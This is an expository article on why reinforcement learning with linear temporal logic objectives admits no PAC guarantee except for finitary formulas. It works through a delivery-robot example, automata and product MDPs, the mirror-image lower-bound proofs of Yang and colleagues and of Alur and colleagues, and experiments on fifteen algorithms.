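# The intractability of reinforcement learning for linear temporal logic objectives

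## Temporal logic, Markov decision processes and what it means to learn

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating requirements on behaviour that continues forever, such as "never enter the danger zone" or "visit the charger again and again". Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs. Since about 2014, researchers have also used it to set goals in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment whose workings it does not know beforehand. The combination is appealing because the goal is exact and nobody has to supply a model of the environment. However, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, for most formulas, no learning algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour after a number of trials fixed in advance. Alur, Bansal and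 colleagues (2021) proved a narrower version of this result at about the same time in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*.

### A robot, a charger and a stairwell

A delivery robot on one floor of an office building starts in the hall and moves in steps. Two routes lead from the hall to the office, a short one past an open stairwell and a detour through a fire door that is shut half the time.

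| State | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Take the detour | Office with probability 0.5, still in the hall with probability 0.5 |
| Hall | Pass the stairwell | Office with probability 0.99, bottom of the stairwell with probability 0.01 |
| Hall | Go to the charger | Charger |
| Office | Return | Hall |
| Charger | Leave | Hall |
| Charger | Wait | Charger |
| Stairwell | Anything | Stairwell, for ever |

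This table is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a start state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The smallest non-zero probability, written p_min, is 0.01 in this table.

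A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under a memoryless policy, the choice depends only on the present state, though it may be random. A policy with memory can use the whole history, which some tasks require. Suppose the robot should deliver exactly once and then stay away from the office. (Le and colleagues (2024) use the same task with a car and a petrol station in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*.) Any memoryless policy gives the robot a fixed probability a of ever getting from the hall to the office. The robot stands in the hall both before and after the delivery, so the probability of exactly one delivery is a(1 − a), which is at most 1/4. One bit of memory, recording whether the delivery has happened, raises this to 1, because the robot can try the detour until it gets through, come back, and then wait at the charger.

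LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the present state. Here they are *office*, *charger* and *stairs*. A labelling function L gives the set of facts that hold in each state, so L(office) = {*office*} and L(hall) is empty. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions. L turns it into an infinite sequence of labels, and each LTL formula is either true or false of that sequence.

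The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a run under it makes the formula true. An LTL objective is the task of maximizing this probability, and a policy is ε-optimal if its satisfaction probability is within ε of the best achievable. For example, always passing the stairwell when in the hall has satisfaction probability 0.99 for "reach the office at least once". For "never fall down the stairs" it has probability 0, because the chance of passing n times without falling is 0.99ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. Always taking the detour has probability 1 for both formulas, because it avoids the stairwell and the chance of finding the door shut n times in a row is 0.5ⁿ, which also tends to 0.

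### Writing the task as a formula

LTL adds four temporal operators to the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→):

- X (next). X ¬*stairs* is true if the robot is out of the stairwell one step from now.
- F (eventually). F *office* is true if the robot reaches the office at some point.
- G (always). G ¬*stairs* is true if the robot never falls.
- U (until). ¬*office* U *charger* is true if the robot keeps out of the office until it has been to the charger.

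Only X and U need their own definitions. Here w is the label sequence and w[j:] is the part from step j onwards. X φ is true of w when φ is true of w[1:]. The formula φ U ψ is true of w when there is some j ≥ 0 such that ψ is true of w[j:] and φ is true of w[k:] for every k < j. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. F and G include the present step. U requires its right-hand side to be true at some step, so a robot that avoids the office forever but never visits the charger violates ¬*office* U *charger*.

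Most of the expressive power comes from nesting the operators. GF *charger* means that at every moment the robot is at the charger or will be later, so it visits the charger infinitely often. FG *charger* means that from some moment on the robot is always at the charger. Formulas like these are common in robotics. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) has a library of task templates that includes "visit" (F), "patrol" (GF), "avoid" (G ¬) and "avoid until" (¬ … U …). Standard reinforcement-learning exercises can also be written this way. As Yang and colleagues point out, balancing a pole on a cart is G *up*, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is FG *up*.

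Designers usually specify a learner's task with a reward function, which assigns a number to each transition. The learner adds up these rewards, counting later ones for less. Choosing the right numbers is hard. Suppose the robot gets one point per delivery and a penalty of ten for falling, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Starting from the hall, always passing the stairwell is then worth about 4.5 and always taking the detour about 3.4. A learner that maximises reward will choose the stairwell, and the robot will certainly fall eventually. The detour becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds roughly 31, a threshold that depends on the discount factor and on the chance of slipping, which the designer does not know. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, cite reward hacking, in which a policy collects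 reward in unintended ways, among the reasons for turning to formal specifications.

A formula removes the trade-off, because how often something good happens does not affect whether the formula is satisfied. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) compares a policy that always makes progress every tenth step with one that has an even chance of making progress at every step or never making any. Under LTL, the slower policy is better. Alur and colleagues add two practical arguments: someone else can check a finished policy against the formula, and the learner can have the formula from the start, whereas it discovers rewards only by encountering them.

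A formula can still fail to express what its writer intended. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives the classic example of a specification that forbids two processes from using a shared resource at the same time but omits the requirement that each eventually gets its turn. A program that never lets either process use the resource satisfies this specification. Similarly, a robot that drives to the charger and stays there satisfies G ¬*stairs* with probability 1.

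### Seven classes of formula

LTL formulas differ widely in what an observer can conclude from a finite part of a run, and these differences also determine what a learner can conclude. Manna and Pnueli made the differences precise using prefixes, the finite beginnings of a run. Given a set of good prefixes, a safety property holds when every prefix of the run is good, and a guarantee property holds when at least one is. A recurrence property holds when infinitely many prefixes are good, and a persistence property holds when all prefixes from some point on are good. Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties form the obligation class. Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence properties form the reactivity class, which includes every LTL formula.

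Yang and colleagues count a seventh class at the bottom, the finitary formulas. A formula is finitary if there is a horizon H such that the first H steps of any run settle whether it is true. (In Manna and Pnueli's own paper "finitary" describes any set of finite sequences, which is a different thing.)

| Class | Formula | Meaning for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | ¬*stairs* ∧ X ¬*stairs* | Out of the stairwell now and at the next step |
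| Guarantee | F *office* | Deliver at least once |
| Safety | G ¬*stairs* | Never fall |
| Obligation | F *office* ∧ G ¬*stairs* | Deliver at least once and never fall |
| Recurrence | GF *charger* | Charge again and again |
| Persistence | FG *charger* | Eventually park at the charger for good |
| Reactivity | GF *office* → GF *charger* | If deliveries never stop, charging never stops either |

A single fall down the stairs refutes the safety formula G ¬*stairs*, but no finite period of safe driving proves it. One delivery to the office proves the guarantee formula F *office*, but no finite delay refutes it. Negation always swaps safety with guarantee, and recurrence with persistence. Finite observation can neither prove nor refute the recurrence formula GF *charger*, since a robot that has charged a thousand times may never charge again, and one that has stopped charging may resume. Only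 finitary formulas, which are exactly those in both the safety and guarantee classes, can always be proved or refuted in bounded time.

Finitary formulas are also the only ones for which the learning guarantee holds, and people seldom write them. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, part of the documentation for the temporal logic software library Spot, classifies 55 widely used specification patterns. Of these, 37 are safety formulas, 12 are recurrence formulas, and the remaining six fall into guarantee, obligation, persistence and reactivity. None is finitary. The patterns come from software verification, so the proportions for learned agents could differ, but requirements on robots look similar. The worked example in the survey by Manganaris and colleagues is a single formula requiring an office robot to visit two rooms infinitely often (recurrence), keep out of a conference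 room while it is busy (safety), and get to the break room once (guarantee).

### Tracking a formula with an automaton

Whether the robot has done what the formula requires depends on its past, which the state of an MDP does not record. The remedy is to run an automaton alongside the MDP. The automaton has finitely many internal states, and at each step it reads one label and changes state accordingly.

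For the robot's full job, GF *office* ∧ GF *charger* ∧ G ¬*stairs*, an automaton with three states, "office due", "charger due" and "failed", is enough. It starts in "office due", moves to "charger due" when it reads *office*, and moves back when it reads *charger*. If it reads *stairs* in either state, it moves to "failed" and stays there. All other labels leave its state unchanged.

An acceptance condition determines which infinite runs through the automaton count as success. Büchi acceptance, the simplest rule in common use, marks certain states or transitions as accepting and accepts a run if it passes through them infinitely often. In the example, the accepting transition is the one from "charger due" back to "office due". Each passage through it completes one round of delivery and charging, and the formula holds exactly when there are infinitely many rounds.

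Some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton, meaning one with a single possible move for each label. Recurrence formulas do have one, but FG *charger* does not, as Spot's documentation notes. One solution is to use a richer acceptance rule such as Rabin's, which pairs things that must happen infinitely often with things that must happen only finitely often. The other is to allow some non-determinism, meaning several possible moves on the same label. The automaton for FG *charger* can then have an optional jump to a second part, where any step away from the charger causes the run to be rejected. The jump becomes one more action for the policy to choose, and the right time to take it is when the robot has parked for good.

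Nondeterministic automata need care here, because a policy has to make their choices without seeing the future. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give an automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters a and b, but only if each letter is guessed correctly in advance. When fair coin tosses generate the letters, the true satisfaction probability is 1, but the probability of guessing every letter correctly is 0. They call an automaton good for MDPs if this discrepancy does not arise in any MDP. Deterministic automata qualify, and so do suitably built limit-deterministic ones, which make no further choices after an accepting transition. Every LTL formula has such a limit-deterministic automaton, so requiring the property does not exclude any formula.

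### The product MDP

Pairing the environment with the automaton gives the product MDP. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. With δ for the automaton's transition rule, its probabilities in the deterministic case are

P×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

(Some papers have the automaton read the label of the state just left, or of the transition, which makes no substantive difference.) The robot's product has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, of which five can occur: hall with office due, office with charger due, hall with charger due, charger with office due, and stairwell with failed. Because the hall appears in two of these pairs, a memoryless policy on the product can take the detour from one and go to the charger from the other. In the building itself, the same policy requires memory, which the automaton's state provides.

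The formula for P× contains the unknown probabilities P(s, a, s′), but a learner can generate experience from the product without knowing them. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) describe the procedure in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. The learner takes a step in the real environment, feeds the resulting label to the automaton, and records the two states as a pair. Alur and colleagues treat this as the simplest case of a sampling-based reduction, a change of the problem that a learner can carry out using the original environment as a black box.

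End components make an infinite requirement easier to handle in the product. An end component is a set of states with some permitted actions in each. These actions never lead out of the set, and they suffice to get from any state in it to any other. In the example, the four pairs outside the stairwell form an end component if passing the stairwell is not permitted. The stairwell forms another. The single pair of charger with office due also forms one if waiting is the only permitted action.

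Hahn and colleagues' 2018 paper quotes two facts about end components from earlier work on verification. The first is that, under any policy, a run ends up inside some end component with probability 1. The second is that once a run has entered an end component, some policy keeps it there forever and uses every permitted action infinitely often. An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting transition. Inside an accepting end component, a policy can ensure that the run takes that transition infinitely often, while a run that settles in any other end component fails. The maximum probability of satisfying the objective is therefore the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) gives the resulting method for a known environment, which is to find the largest accepting end components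 and then maximise the probability of reaching one.

The robot starts inside an accepting component, so its best satisfaction probability is 1. If it started instead on a landing whose only route into the hall ran past the stairwell, with the same one-in-a-hundred risk, the landing would belong to no end component and the best achievable probability would be 0.99. Reaching an accepting component doesn't guarantee success, because a robot that reaches the charger and waits there for ever stays inside the component and still fails. Le and colleagues have to work around this when they turn formulas into rewards.

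A reachability objective is to reach some target state eventually, as in F *office*. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats reachability as the core problem for all of LTL. It also points out that the set of states from which success is certain depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. When the transition table is known, graph algorithms find this set quickly. But a learner has to discover which transitions are possible, and it may not see a very rare one for a long time.

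### What the learner has to work with

Under the standard assumption, as Alur and colleagues set it out, the learner knows the states, the actions, the start state and the formula, and can read off the labels, but does not know P. It has a simulator that can reset the environment to the start state or, given an action, draw the next state at random according to P and return it. The simulator may be the physical robot, in which case a reset means carrying it back to the hall.

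Yang and colleagues also consider a stronger tool, the generative model, which returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses. With a generative model, the learner can test the stairwell route ten thousand times in a row without ever travelling to the hall. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which each sample must start either where the last one ended or at the start state. Anything impossible with a generative model is therefore also impossible for a reinforcement learner, which is why Yang and colleagues prove their negative result for the stronger tool.

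Since samples are random, no learner can be sure of finding a good policy: it might have a freak run of luck and see nothing typical. The reasonable thing to ask for is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which has two tolerances. One, ε, is how far the policy may fall short of the best, and the other, δ, is how often the whole procedure may fail. In the version of Yang and colleagues, the learner draws N transitions, stops and outputs a policy π, and the requirement is

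Pr( V(π) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where V(π) is the satisfaction probability of π and V* the best achievable. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 training campaigns in 100 should end with a policy within five percentage points of the optimum. The sample size N may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and it may depend on the formula. It may not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them and could not work out when to stop.

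Alur and colleagues use a different version, in which the learner never stops and outputs a new policy at every iteration. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most N of these policies fail to be ε-optimal. This limits how many bad policies there are but not when they occur, so a user cannot tell whether the current one is bad. The two versions are still close, because if the second kind of learner runs for N/δ iterations and one of its policies is picked at random, that policy is bad with probability at most 2δ.

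Both promises are realistic for ordinary rewards. Efficient algorithms with PAC guarantees have long existed for discounted rewards. Perez and colleagues explain that this is possible because, with discounting or a finite horizon, a small error in the estimated probabilities causes only a small error in the value of a policy. LTL objectives lack this stability. If the chance of slipping at the stairwell rose from zero to one in a billion, the probability that always going that way satisfies G ¬*stairs* would fall from 1 to 0.

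### Two meanings of "intractable"

A learning problem can be hard because it requires too many samples or too much computation, and researchers use "intractable" for both. Sample complexity is the number of transitions a learner must observe. Computational complexity is the amount of computation needed to find a policy from the available information, and it can be large even when the MDP is fully known.

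The robot example shows that the number of samples a problem needs can be very different from the amount of computation it needs. For G ¬*stairs* the automaton is tiny, and anyone with the transition table can find the optimal policy by hand. Without the table, no fixed number of samples is enough for a guarantee that holds for every possible probability of slipping. If the table is known but the formula is a page of interlocking conditions, no samples are needed, but the computation can be much harder. Computing an optimal policy takes time polynomial in the size of the product, as Perez and colleagues note for the common acceptance rules, but the automaton inside that product can be vastly larger than the formula.

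The PAC framework for MDPs usually requires a learner to be efficient in both samples and computation. Yang and colleagues drop the computation requirement, so "(in)tractability" in their title refers only to the number of samples needed. Their negative result holds even for a learner with unlimited computing time. They also show that every finitary formula is learnable, but this result does not limit how long the computation takes.

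## Why no finite number of samples is enough

No finite amount of data can distinguish an event that never happens from one that is too rare to have happened yet. In most learning problems this does little harm, because such a rare event hardly affects the outcome. But LTL formulas describe runs that never end, and a policy that takes the same tiny risk at every step will eventually suffer the consequence with probability 1. Yang and colleagues used this fact to prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. Finitary formulas are learnable because they amount to an ordinary reward collected over a fixed number of steps. Proving that no other formula is learnable is harder, and that result has larger consequences.

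Researchers had suspected something like this for years. Perez and colleagues point to Daca and others, who presented a method in 2017 for checking LTL properties of Markov chains (MDPs with no choice of action) from samples and remarked that "some information about the Markov chain is necessary" for statistical guarantees. Yang and colleagues list three papers that reported slow learning on infinite-horizon properties, and another, by Littman and others, that described one formula that was intractable in one environment. Nobody had worked out which formulas are intractable.

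### Two mirror-image environments

The proof begins with two environments, each with three states: a start state g, a goal h and a trap q. The agent cannot leave h or q. In g it has two actions, a₁ and a₂, which usually leave it in g.

| Action in g | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | To h with probability p, otherwise still in g | To q with probability p, otherwise still in g |
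| a₂ | To q with probability p, otherwise still in g | To h with probability p, otherwise still in g |

The objective is F h. In environment 1 the best policy is always to choose a₁. The chance of still being in g after n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so this policy reaches h with probability 1. In environment 2 the same holds for always choosing a₂. These probabilities don't depend on the size of p. If p is one in a million, the agent takes a million steps on average to reach h, but it still satisfies F h with probability 1.

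An agent can find out which environment it is in only by trying the actions. As long as every try leaves it in g, it learns nothing about which action is which.

### Deriving the lower bound

Yang and colleagues turn this into a minimum number of samples. Let V₁(π) and V₂(π) be the satisfaction probabilities of a policy π in the two environments. For every policy, including those that use memory and randomness,

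V₁(π) + V₂(π) = 1.

Both actions leave g with the same probability p, so the run eventually leaves g with probability 1, and at the same pace in both environments. If it leaves on a₁, it lands in h in environment 1 and in q in environment 2. If it leaves on a₂, the reverse happens. So V₁(π) is the probability of leaving on a₁, V₂(π) is the probability of leaving on a₂, and the two sum to 1. The best achievable value in each environment is 1, so for any ε below 1/2, an ε-optimal policy needs a value above 1/2, which π cannot have in both.

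Suppose the learner has drawn N samples and none of them left g. Any such data set is equally likely in both environments, because they differ only in where the exits lead. The learner therefore outputs any given policy with the same probability in both. Let c₁ and c₂ be the probabilities that its output is ε-optimal in environments 1 and 2, given that no sample left g. Since no policy is ε-optimal in both, c₁ + c₂ ≤ 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2. For example, a learner that always guesses a₁ when no sample has left g has c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.

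At most N samples start in g, and each stays there with probability 1 − p, so the probability of seeing no exit is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In whichever environment has the smaller c, the learner then fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. A PAC guarantee allows it to fail with probability at most δ, so

½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ.

Multiplying by 2, taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

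N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly (1/p) · ln(1/(2δ)). With δ = 0.05, the bound works out as follows.

| p | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | about 2,300 |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million |
| 0.000000001 | about 2.3 billion |

The accuracy ε does not appear in the bound, so the minimum number of samples is the same whether the policy must come within 49 percentage points of the best or within one. The confidence δ matters only through its logarithm, and cutting it from 0.05 to 0.0005 triples the minimum. For δ of 1/2 or more, the bound requires no samples, because a coin toss between the two actions is right half the time.

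Each of these numbers is achievable, and for this pair a learner that knew p could match the bound exactly. It would try a₁ N times in g. A single exit would show which environment it was in, and if there was none, it would toss a coin, failing with probability exactly ½(1 − p)ᴺ. But the learner does not know p, and a PAC guarantee must fix N without it. The numbers of states and actions don't help set N, because they are three and two whatever p is. So for any N, the guarantee fails for some p. With a billion samples and p = 10⁻¹², the learner sees an exit with probability about 0.001, and in one of the two environments it outputs a bad policy almost half the time.

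The definition that Yang and colleagues use requires N to grow at most polynomially, but the argument rules out every finite N, so a faster-growing sample size would not work either. For this reason, Yang (2025), in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, drops the polynomial condition and lets N be any function of the quantities the learner knows. A generative model doesn't help either, because the bound already covers a learner that starts all N samples in g, the only state where there is anything to learn.

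A fair objection is that these environments are hard only because the goal takes so long to reach. With p = 10⁻¹², even the best policy takes a trillion steps on average to reach it, and a designer may not care which action is better on that timescale. Discounting makes such distant differences negligible. If reaching h earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and p is one in a million, the right action is worth about 0.0001 and the wrong one 0, so every policy is near-optimal. Under the LTL objective F h, the same two actions have values 1 and 0.

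The strength of the objection depends on how long the finished policy will run compared with how long the learner trained. Suppose a robot trains for a million steps in a building with a hazard that strikes on average once in ten million steps. The chance that it never encounters the hazard in training is about 90%. A thousand copies of the robot, each working for a million steps, will encounter it about a hundred times between them.

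### From one formula to all the others

So far the bound covers only the formula F h. To extend it to other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for infinite label sequences in which no finite prefix settles whether the formula is true. They consider a sequence that starts with a finite block A and then repeats a finite block B forever. They call this sequence uncommittable if there are finite blocks C and D such that, after A and any number of repetitions of B, switching to C and then repeating D forever always reverses whether the formula is true.

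| Formula | Uncommittable sequence | Verdict | Switch after any number of steps | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F h | Never h | False | h once | True |
| G ¬q | Never q | True | q once | False |
| GF a | a at every step | True | Never a again | False |
| GF a | Never a | False | a at every step from then on | True |

The finitary formula X a has no such sequence. Its truth depends only on the second label, so later labels cannot change it.

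An uncommittable sequence can be used to build a new pair of mirror-image environments. The state g becomes a chain of states whose labels are A followed by B. At the end of B the agent chooses an action. With probability 1 − p it returns to the start of B, and with probability p it moves to one of two regions. In one region the labels keep repeating B, so the full label sequence is the same as if the agent had never left. In the other, the labels are C once and then D repeatedly. Entering one of these regions makes the formula true, and entering the other makes it false. In environment 1, a₁ leads to the region that makes the formula true and a₂ leads to the other, while in environment 2 the two actions are swapped.

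Under any policy, the agent eventually leaves the loop with probability 1, and the formula is then true exactly when the agent left for the good region. A policy's satisfaction probability therefore equals its probability of reaching the good region, so the problem is the same as for F h. The same derivation applies, and N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p) holds for the new formula too.

For F h, the recipe produces the original pair with one small change. A is empty and B is a single unlabelled state. Both exits end in an unlabelled state that loops forever, but only the good exit passes through a state labelled h first.

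For GF a, let a stand for *charger*, so the robot must charge again and again, and use the sequence in which it charges at every step. B is then a single state labelled *charger*. The good exit leads to another charger, where the robot stays forever. The bad exit leads to a place with no charger and no way back. While the robot is in the loop, it keeps charging under either action, as GF *charger* requires. It can't stay in the loop, because each action leaves it with probability p per step. But a learner whose samples all fall inside the loop has only seen both actions keep the robot charging, so it can't tell that one of them ends in permanent loss of power.

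The construction could also start from the other sequence for GF a, in which the robot never charges. Both actions then produce records with no charging, even though one of them would eventually lead the robot to satisfy the formula. With either starting sequence, the record so far provides no evidence, because no finite period of charging or not charging determines whether a recurrence formula holds.

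It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable sequence. Yang and colleagues do this with a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula, which always exists. Call a cycle in the automaton accepting if going round it forever satisfies the acceptance condition, and rejecting otherwise. Suppose the formula is not a guarantee formula. If no reachable accepting cycle had a path to a rejecting one, the formula would be certain to hold once a run reached an accepting cycle. A finite prefix would then always be enough to prove that the formula holds, so it would be a guarantee formula, which contradicts the assumption. Some reachable accepting cycle therefore has a path to a rejecting cycle. The labels on the path to the accepting cycle give A, those around that cycle give B, those on the path from it to the rejecting cycle give C, and those around the rejecting cycle give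 D.

By the same argument with the roles exchanged, a formula that is not a safety formula has a rejecting cycle from which a run can still reach an accepting one. Finitary formulas are those in both classes, so a non-finitary formula is outside at least one class and has at least one kind of uncommittable sequence. F *office* is outside only the safety class, and its automaton can go from "not delivered yet" to "delivered" but not back. GF *charger* is outside both, and its automaton can alternate between charging and not charging forever.

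The size of the environments and the lengths of A, B, C and D depend on the formula but not on p. So letting the sample size depend on the formula, as the PAC definition does, doesn't make a finite number of samples enough.

Yang's thesis later proves that any continuous objective is PAC-learnable in terms of samples. Continuous roughly means that the distant future of a run has little influence on its value. An LTL formula is discontinuous at its uncommittable sequences, because two runs can agree for any finite number of steps and still have opposite verdicts.

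### A separate proof for safety

Alur and colleagues similarly proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for the class of safety specifications. In the delivery robot example, their proof uses two parking bays at the top of the stairs. The robot starts in bay A and can either stay there or move permanently to bay B. A robot parked in a level bay is safe forever, but in a sloping bay it rolls down the stairs with a small probability r at each step. The objective is G ¬*stairs*.

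In one building only bay B slopes, and in another only bay A does. In the first, the robot has to stay in bay A, so a policy within ε of the best must keep it there forever with probability at least 1 − ε. In the second, a robot following the same policy falls down the stairs with probability at least 1 − ε, although moving to bay B at once would have been perfectly safe. For ε below 1/2, therefore, no policy is ε-optimal in both buildings.

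Suppose a learner that never stops guarantees, with probability at least 0.9, that at most N of its policies are bad. Alur and colleagues look at its first K = 2N + 1 policies. Each is bad in at least one of the two buildings, so more than N of them are bad in at least one building.

The proof then takes r small enough that (1 − r)ᴷ ≥ 0.9. In either sloping building, the first K samples will show no rolling with probability at least 0.9, and the data will look just like those from a third building where both bays are level. The guarantee also holds with probability at least 0.9, so both events happen together with probability at least 0.8. The level building produces these uneventful samples at least as often. In that building, the learner must therefore output a sequence that suits a sloping bay A with probability at least 0.8, and one that suits a sloping bay B with probability at least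 0.8. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6. If N is 1,000, a slope that moves the robot once in about 19,000 steps is gentle enough to produce the contradiction.

Alur and colleagues note that a modified proof gives the same result for reachability. The two theorems overlap but differ in scope.

| | Yang and colleagues | Alur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
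| Result | Every non-finitary formula is unlearnable, and every finitary one is learnable | Some safety specification is unlearnable |
| Safety formulas considered | The whole safety class | Those of the form G(a₁ ∨ a₂ ∨ … ∨ aₙ) |
| How the learner gets samples | Generative model | Simulator with resets |
| What N counts | Transitions drawn before the learner stops | Bad policies output over an endless run |
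| How N may grow | Polynomially | In any way |

The difference in the top row matters most. Yang and colleagues construct a counterexample for each non-finitary formula, so the failure isn't limited to a few awkward formulas that a designer could avoid. The remaining differences are smaller. Yang and colleagues say that their proof adapts to the other way of counting N, and they believe that the proof for safety would also work with a generative model. Alur and colleagues believe that their results hold without resets.

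### Small errors with large effects

Alur and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that LTL objectives are not robust to small errors in the estimated probabilities. An objective is robust if, for every environment and every ε, there is an error margin such that whenever all of a model's probabilities are within that margin of the true ones, a policy that is optimal in the model is ε-optimal in the real environment. Discounted reward is robust in this sense, by a lemma that Kearns and Singh proved in 2002.

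Safety is not, as Alur and colleagues show with an example adapted from Littman and others. In the robot version of their example, the robot is parked on a level spot, where it is safe forever. Its only other action is to back out, which always ends at the bottom of the stairs. The best policy is to stay parked, which satisfies the objective with probability 1.

Now suppose the learner's model is wrong by a tiny amount r in two places. In the model, a parked robot rolls away with probability r at each step, and a robot that backs out reaches a landing where nothing can happen to it with probability r. Staying parked forever then leads to a fall with probability 1 in the model. Backing out at once avoids a fall with probability r, and no policy does better in the model. The model's optimal policy is therefore to back out immediately, which in the real building makes the robot fall down the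 stairs every time. This is true for every r above 0, so more accurate estimates do not help unless they are exact.

The mirror-image environments for F h show a milder form of the problem. In each environment, the right action still looks better whenever the estimates are off by less than p/2. But this margin shrinks with p, so no single margin works for every p. A PAC guarantee needs such a margin because N cannot depend on the transition probabilities.

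Objectives that involve no logic can have the same defect. One such objective is to maximize the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted reward. Yang and colleagues note that researchers already knew that average-reward learning lacks guarantees without extra assumptions about the environment. Alur and colleagues derive this from their theorem on safety. Suppose the robot earns one point for every step until it falls and none afterwards. The long-run average is then 1 if it never falls and 0 if it does, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying G ¬*stairs*. A PAC algorithm for average reward would therefore be a PAC algorithm for safety, which does not exist.

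Even with discounting, a finite number of samples is not always enough. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) studies risk-sensitive discounted learners, whose utility function expresses how much the designer minds bad outcomes. For essentially every utility function that is not finite everywhere, no algorithm has a PAC guarantee. The proof again uses a family of MDPs that differ in one unknown transition probability p. When an outcome can be infinitely bad, the difference between a probability of 0 and a probability of 10⁻¹² is decisive, however heavily the learner discounts the future.

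### Fifteen algorithms on the mirror-image problem

A lower bound applies to every learner, including those already in use. Yang and colleagues tested how existing algorithms behave as p shrinks. They combined five published ways of attaching rewards to the product MDP with three standard learning methods (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA) and ran the resulting 15 algorithms on two tasks.

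One task was F h in the mirror-image environment, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. Training was repeated for each of the 105 settings until there was a precise estimate of how often the learned policy was within ε = 0.1 of the best. The other task was to reach a goal on a grid where some squares trap the agent forever and, on the rest, a move fails with probability p and leaves the agent where it is. For this task, p ranged from 0.9 to 0.6 and sample sizes ranged from 3,540 to 90,000, or to 150,000 for algorithms that needed longer.

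For each p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increased. In the mirror-image environment, smaller values of p moved the curve to the right. Yang and colleagues report that the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate "grows exponentially" as p decreases. They report the same conclusion for the other algorithms and the grid.

This is consistent with the lower bound, which grows only in proportion to 1/p, because the experiment divided p by √10 (about 3.16) at each step rather than lowering it by equal amounts. The table gives the theoretical minimum for a success rate of 90% (δ = 0.1).

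| Step | p | 1/p | Lower bound on N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 32 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 100 | 161 |
| 4 | 0.0032 | 316 | 509 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,609 |

Each row needs about 3.16 times as many samples as the one above, so the bound grows exponentially with the step number but is proportional to 1/p. The experiment shows no sign of growth exponential in 1/p, which would be far worse. Yang and colleagues chose learning settings under which all the algorithms converged within 100,000 steps, even though 1/p rose from 10 to 1,000.

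The grid is weaker evidence than the mirror-image task. Even when the grid is stickiest, one move in ten succeeds, so it contains no rare transitions, and p varies over a narrow range. The grid does show that the number of samples needed also depends on transition probabilities in a less artificial environment. A user who doesn't know those probabilities can't tell which S-shaped curve applies, and so can't tell from the number of samples alone whether training has been long enough.

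### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about the worst case over all environments. For any particular environment in the mirror-image family, a finite number of samples is enough, roughly 1/p times a small factor, but no single number is enough for all of them. Good results on standard tests therefore don't contradict the theorem. For example, balancing a pole on a cart has the non-finitary objective G *up*, and many algorithms learn to do it well. Yang imagines the cart on a planet with unknown laws of physics, where no algorithm could promise a near-optimal policy. Alur and colleagues also observe that existing methods work in practice, even in environments with continuous states. They suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible, and that the theory needs better measures to capture it. A known lower limit on p_min, for instance, is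 enough to block the proof, because p can then no longer shrink towards zero.

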